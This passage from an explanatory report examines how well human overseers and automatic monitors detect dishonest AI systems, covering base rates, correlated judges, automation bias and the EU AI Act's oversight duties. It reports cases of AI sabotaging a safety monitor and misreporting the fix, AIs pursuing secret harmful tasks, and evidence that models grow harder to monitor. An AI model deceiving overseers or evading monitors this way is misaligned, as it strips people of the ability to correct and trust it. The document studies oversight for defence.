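chance of dishonesty after "seems dishonest" = (0.47 × 0.01) ÷ (0.47 × 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.99) ≈ 1.2%

chance of dishonesty after "seems honest" = (0.53 × 0.01) ÷ (0.53 × 0.01 + 0.61 × 0.99) ≈ 0.87%

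The chance that the AI was dishonest was 1% before the overseer read anything, so the reading has hardly changed it. The 1% is only an example, because nobody knows the real base rate. If half of the AIs were dishonest, a verdict of "dishonest" would raise the chance from 50% to about 55%, and a verdict of "honest" would lower it to about 46%.

A verdict is useful only if it changes what the overseer should do. Stopping an honest AI does some harm, and leaving a dishonest one running usually does more. With a 1% base rate of dishonesty, this overseer's verdicts are useful only if leaving a dishonest AI running is between about 82 and 114 times as harmful as stopping an honest one. Below that range it is better to stop none of the AIs, and above it to stop all of them, whatever the overseer thinks of each conversation.

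The next table shows how good an overseer would have to be for a verdict to count for more.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | After "seems dishonest" | After "seems honest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge of human lies | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.87% |
| Perceptive, even-handed judge | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 2.3% | 0.43% |
| Accusations are right half the time | 47% | 0.47% | 2.5 | 50% | 0.54% |
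| "Seems honest" cuts the risk tenfold | 94% | 39% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 0.10% |

An overseer could miss more than half of the dishonest AIs and still be right in half of its accusations, but only if it accused no more than about one in 210 honest AIs. Among the experiments in which people judged AIs, the debates with verified quotations came closest to the sensitivity this requires, reaching about 1.7.

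Suspicions that people raise without being asked may be more informative. In Sabour and colleagues' advice experiment, 15% of people with a manipulative adviser mentioned a possible motive, compared with 1.3% of people with a neutral one. If 1% of advisers were dishonest, such a comment would raise the chance that a particular adviser was dishonest to about 11%, while silence would lower it only to 0.86%. One more false accusation in the experiment would have reduced the 11% figure to 6%. An organisation should therefore take unprompted complaints seriously but not treat their absence as evidence that a system is honest.

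### Several overseers reading the same text

Adding overseers helps if they make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, averaging the impressions of N overseers multiplies sensitivity by √N, so about 150 average judges could together reach a d′ of 2.5. But overseers who read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes, and then the number of independent overseers they are worth is

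N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ is how strongly two overseers' impressions agree for reasons unrelated to whether the AI is honest. If ρ were 0.3, ten overseers would be worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred would be worth 3.3. No number of further overseers would raise the group's d′ above about 0.37.

Nobody has measured ρ for overseers of AI, but there are reasons to expect it to be high. People tend to rely on the same impressions, such as fluency and apparent competence. Training on human approval also favours answers that convince a typical reader, so a wrong answer that remains after training is likely to fool many readers.

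Results from Xu and colleagues fit this. When an AI defended wrong answers to quiz questions, individual raters judged 73.3% of transcripts correctly. A majority vote among three such raters with independent errors would be right about 82% of the time:

0.733³ + 3 × 0.733² × 0.267 ≈ 0.82

The actual majority vote was right 73.3% of the time, no better than a single rater. With only 60 transcripts, some of the shortfall could be due to chance. When the AI had a secret harmful task during office work, voting didn't help because most individual judgments were wrong. Individuals were right 43.8% of the time and the majority 42.2%.

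Overseers help one another more when they look at different things. One could read the system prompt, another check facts, and a third compare a thousand conversations. They also need to know who is responsible for what. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

### From volunteers to professional overseers

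Most participants in the experiments were students, online workers or festival visitors. Professional overseers may do better, likely because of their training, suspicion and access to facts. Suspicion alone seems to help little, since players of the detective game knew that one chatbot could lie and still did only slightly better than chance. Access to facts helped people much more in catching human lies and judging debates.

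Professionals also face automation bias, which researchers have studied since long before chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People may act on a system's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms along with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

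AI training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped.

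Other professionals followed wrong advice much less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so 7% isn't the chance of following wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

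People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An overseer who did the same would often overrule an AI that was working properly.

When people saw the AI's answer may explain part of this disagreement. The pathologists and cadets gave their own answer first, which may have made them harder to sway, while the radiologists had the AI's rating as they read. But the studies also differ in many other ways. Motivation may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four without it had experts doing tasks like their own work, while many of the others used online workers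 with no stake in the result.

In nearly all of this research, the AI made mistakes but wasn't trying to win an argument, and the doctor could check its answers against a scan or a case description. An overseer looking for a hidden objective may face a system that argues better than champion debaters, with no comparable evidence of its purpose to check.

Overseers may also depend on the AI for their information. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, someone who read only the saboteur's own report would have believed that the saboteur had fixed the safety monitor. Help from an AI has a similar weakness. For questions on which an AI had little confidence, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI alone had been right, but only by 5.3 points where it had been wrong, and that smaller gain could be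 due to chance.

Some specialists who test new models also say they now get far less time to do so before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Gaube and colleagues write that people are bad at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort.

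### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. According to the Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

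None of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed on July 8, 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Separate checks prevent one person from copying the other, but two people comparing the same pair of photographs may still make the same mistake, particularly if the system has picked out a stranger who looks a lot like the person it was searching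 for.

The article is also poorly suited to catching hidden objectives. It requires overseers who can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but an assistant that steers customers towards one product may show none of these. A bookshop's assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. Requiring awareness of automation bias is also modest compared with the training of the doctors in Pakistan, who had taken a whole course on using AI critically.

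### Whether these duties give false assurance

Critics argue that requiring human oversight can make people less safe. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to companies' vague environmental claims about their products. They cite researcher Ben Green's argument that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid blame for the harm. Oversight may reassure people even if it is ineffective. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they hear that a human is involved.

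Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the EU's data protection law cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing". Adding a person who approves whatever the computer recommends could therefore leave the people affected with less legal protection, depending on how courts treat such token involvement.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the person. With a better AI, the pair can improve and still fall further behind the AI working alone, so it doesn't follow, as Wilson and colleagues infer, that better models may lead to worse outcomes. But the review does undermine the assumption that adding a person must make a good system's decisions more accurate.

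Defenders reply that this is a criticism of bad oversight, which the law doesn't permit. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) stresses that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so an organisation can have a person in the loop and still fail to comply. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn of an "illusion of human control", in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe.

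This is a reasonable defence of the law's wording, but someone still has to show that a particular arrangement works. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* acknowledges that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness without an agreed standard for "safe enough". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an overseer needs, drawn from earlier research: the power to affect the system, access to relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A stop button provides only the first. An overseer with excellent judgement and full authority will still leave a dishonest AI running if nothing in the conversation reveals the dishonesty.

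There are broadly three views about what overseers should do instead, or as well. They overlap, and few people hold any in a pure form.

### Training people to judge

Gaube and colleagues want to keep human judgement central. In their framework, organisations deliberately assign oversight, train people for it and divide it between several roles. A radiologist might correct individual reports, while a developer looks for patterns over weeks and a compliance officer checks that everyone follows the rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training should include cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and that overruling it shouldn't damage anyone's career.

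There are good arguments for keeping people involved in oversight. Some decisions, such as whether an outcome is fair, depend on values as well as facts. People also notice some things AI misses, such as the everyday signs of fraud in Xu and colleagues' transcripts. And cases already known to be wrong can give overseers the kind of quick feedback that helped people resist an adviser that was always wrong.

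Such cases would also let an organisation measure its overseers' hit and false alarm rates, which most organisations can only guess at now. The false alarm rate takes more work to establish. An overseer would have to judge about 600 honest cases without a false accusation before the organisation could be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

The evidence that training works is weaker. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes its benefits as inconsistent. People learn to catch wrong diagnoses from training cases that contain them, but learning to recognise hidden objectives requires realistic examples, which are scarce. Overseers may also learn only the patterns in those examples and miss an AI that behaves differently. Gaube and colleagues accept that overseeing systems of many interacting AIs in real time may not be feasible.

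### Giving people only what they can check

Another approach is to ask people smaller questions they can answer reliably, instead of whether an AI seems honest. Irving and colleagues' debate proposal aims to do this by having two AIs narrow their dispute until the judge can check what remains. Levine similarly advises investigators of human lies to ignore demeanour and check details.

Xu and colleagues tested a simple version in which an AI split hard questions into parts and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. Human accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that needed a fact search, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because there were few questions of each kind. Accuracy did not change on the tasks about detecting deception.

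That zero is partly due to the question being divided poorly, which a better prompt might fix. But an intention is harder to split into checkable parts than a calculation. A customer in the bookshop can check all five descriptions and still not know why one is much warmer than the others.

For many purposes, people can check an AI's work instead of judging its sincerity. Someone who runs a program against thorough tests doesn't need to know whether the AI that wrote it was sincere, just as the travellers in the Paris experiment could choose the better hotel by comparing prices and ratings. Checking is least reliable when the work is too large to check or its faults appear only later, which is also when people most want to know an AI's intentions.

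### Evidence from outside the conversation

The remaining view is that trust should rest on evidence the AI can't supply just by being persuasive. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews. It describes the safety of advanced AI as increasingly dependent on auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. These methods don't depend on whether a user finds the AI sincere.

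A model's written reasoning is one source of evidence about its intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several leading laboratories and institutes, proposes monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but acknowledges that monitoring is imperfect and will miss some misbehaviour. The reasoning is also text that the model produces, so it is less independent than, say, a log of which files the model changed.

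Outside evidence can help people who are also getting advice from an AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. The ratings also measured medical accuracy, and other models might be worse at spotting a hidden purpose or might miss the same things as the first model.

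Outside evidence could become scarcer. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Audits can also miss things, especially objectives that nobody planted. And someone still has to read the evidence and decide what to do, so this approach changes the overseer's job without removing it.

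An automatic monitor could make the overseer's job much easier. Suppose a monitor examines records of what each AI did, and flags 80% of the dishonest AIs and 2% of the honest ones. If 1% of all the AIs are dishonest, about 29% of the flagged ones would be dishonest. The table shows what an overseer's verdict would then add, assuming that the overseer and the monitor make independent errors.

| Overseer | Flagged AI seems dishonest | Flagged AI seems honest |
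|---|---|---|
| Average judge (47% hits, 39% false alarms) | 33% | 26% |
| Perceptive judge (70% hits, 30% false alarms) | 49% | 15% |

With the monitor, an organisation could reasonably use the perceptive judge's opinion to decide which AIs to stop first, although that opinion alone raised the estimated chance of dishonesty only from 1% to 2.3%. The average judge's opinion still adds little, so the organisation would do better to give that judge the monitor's records than another copy of the conversation.
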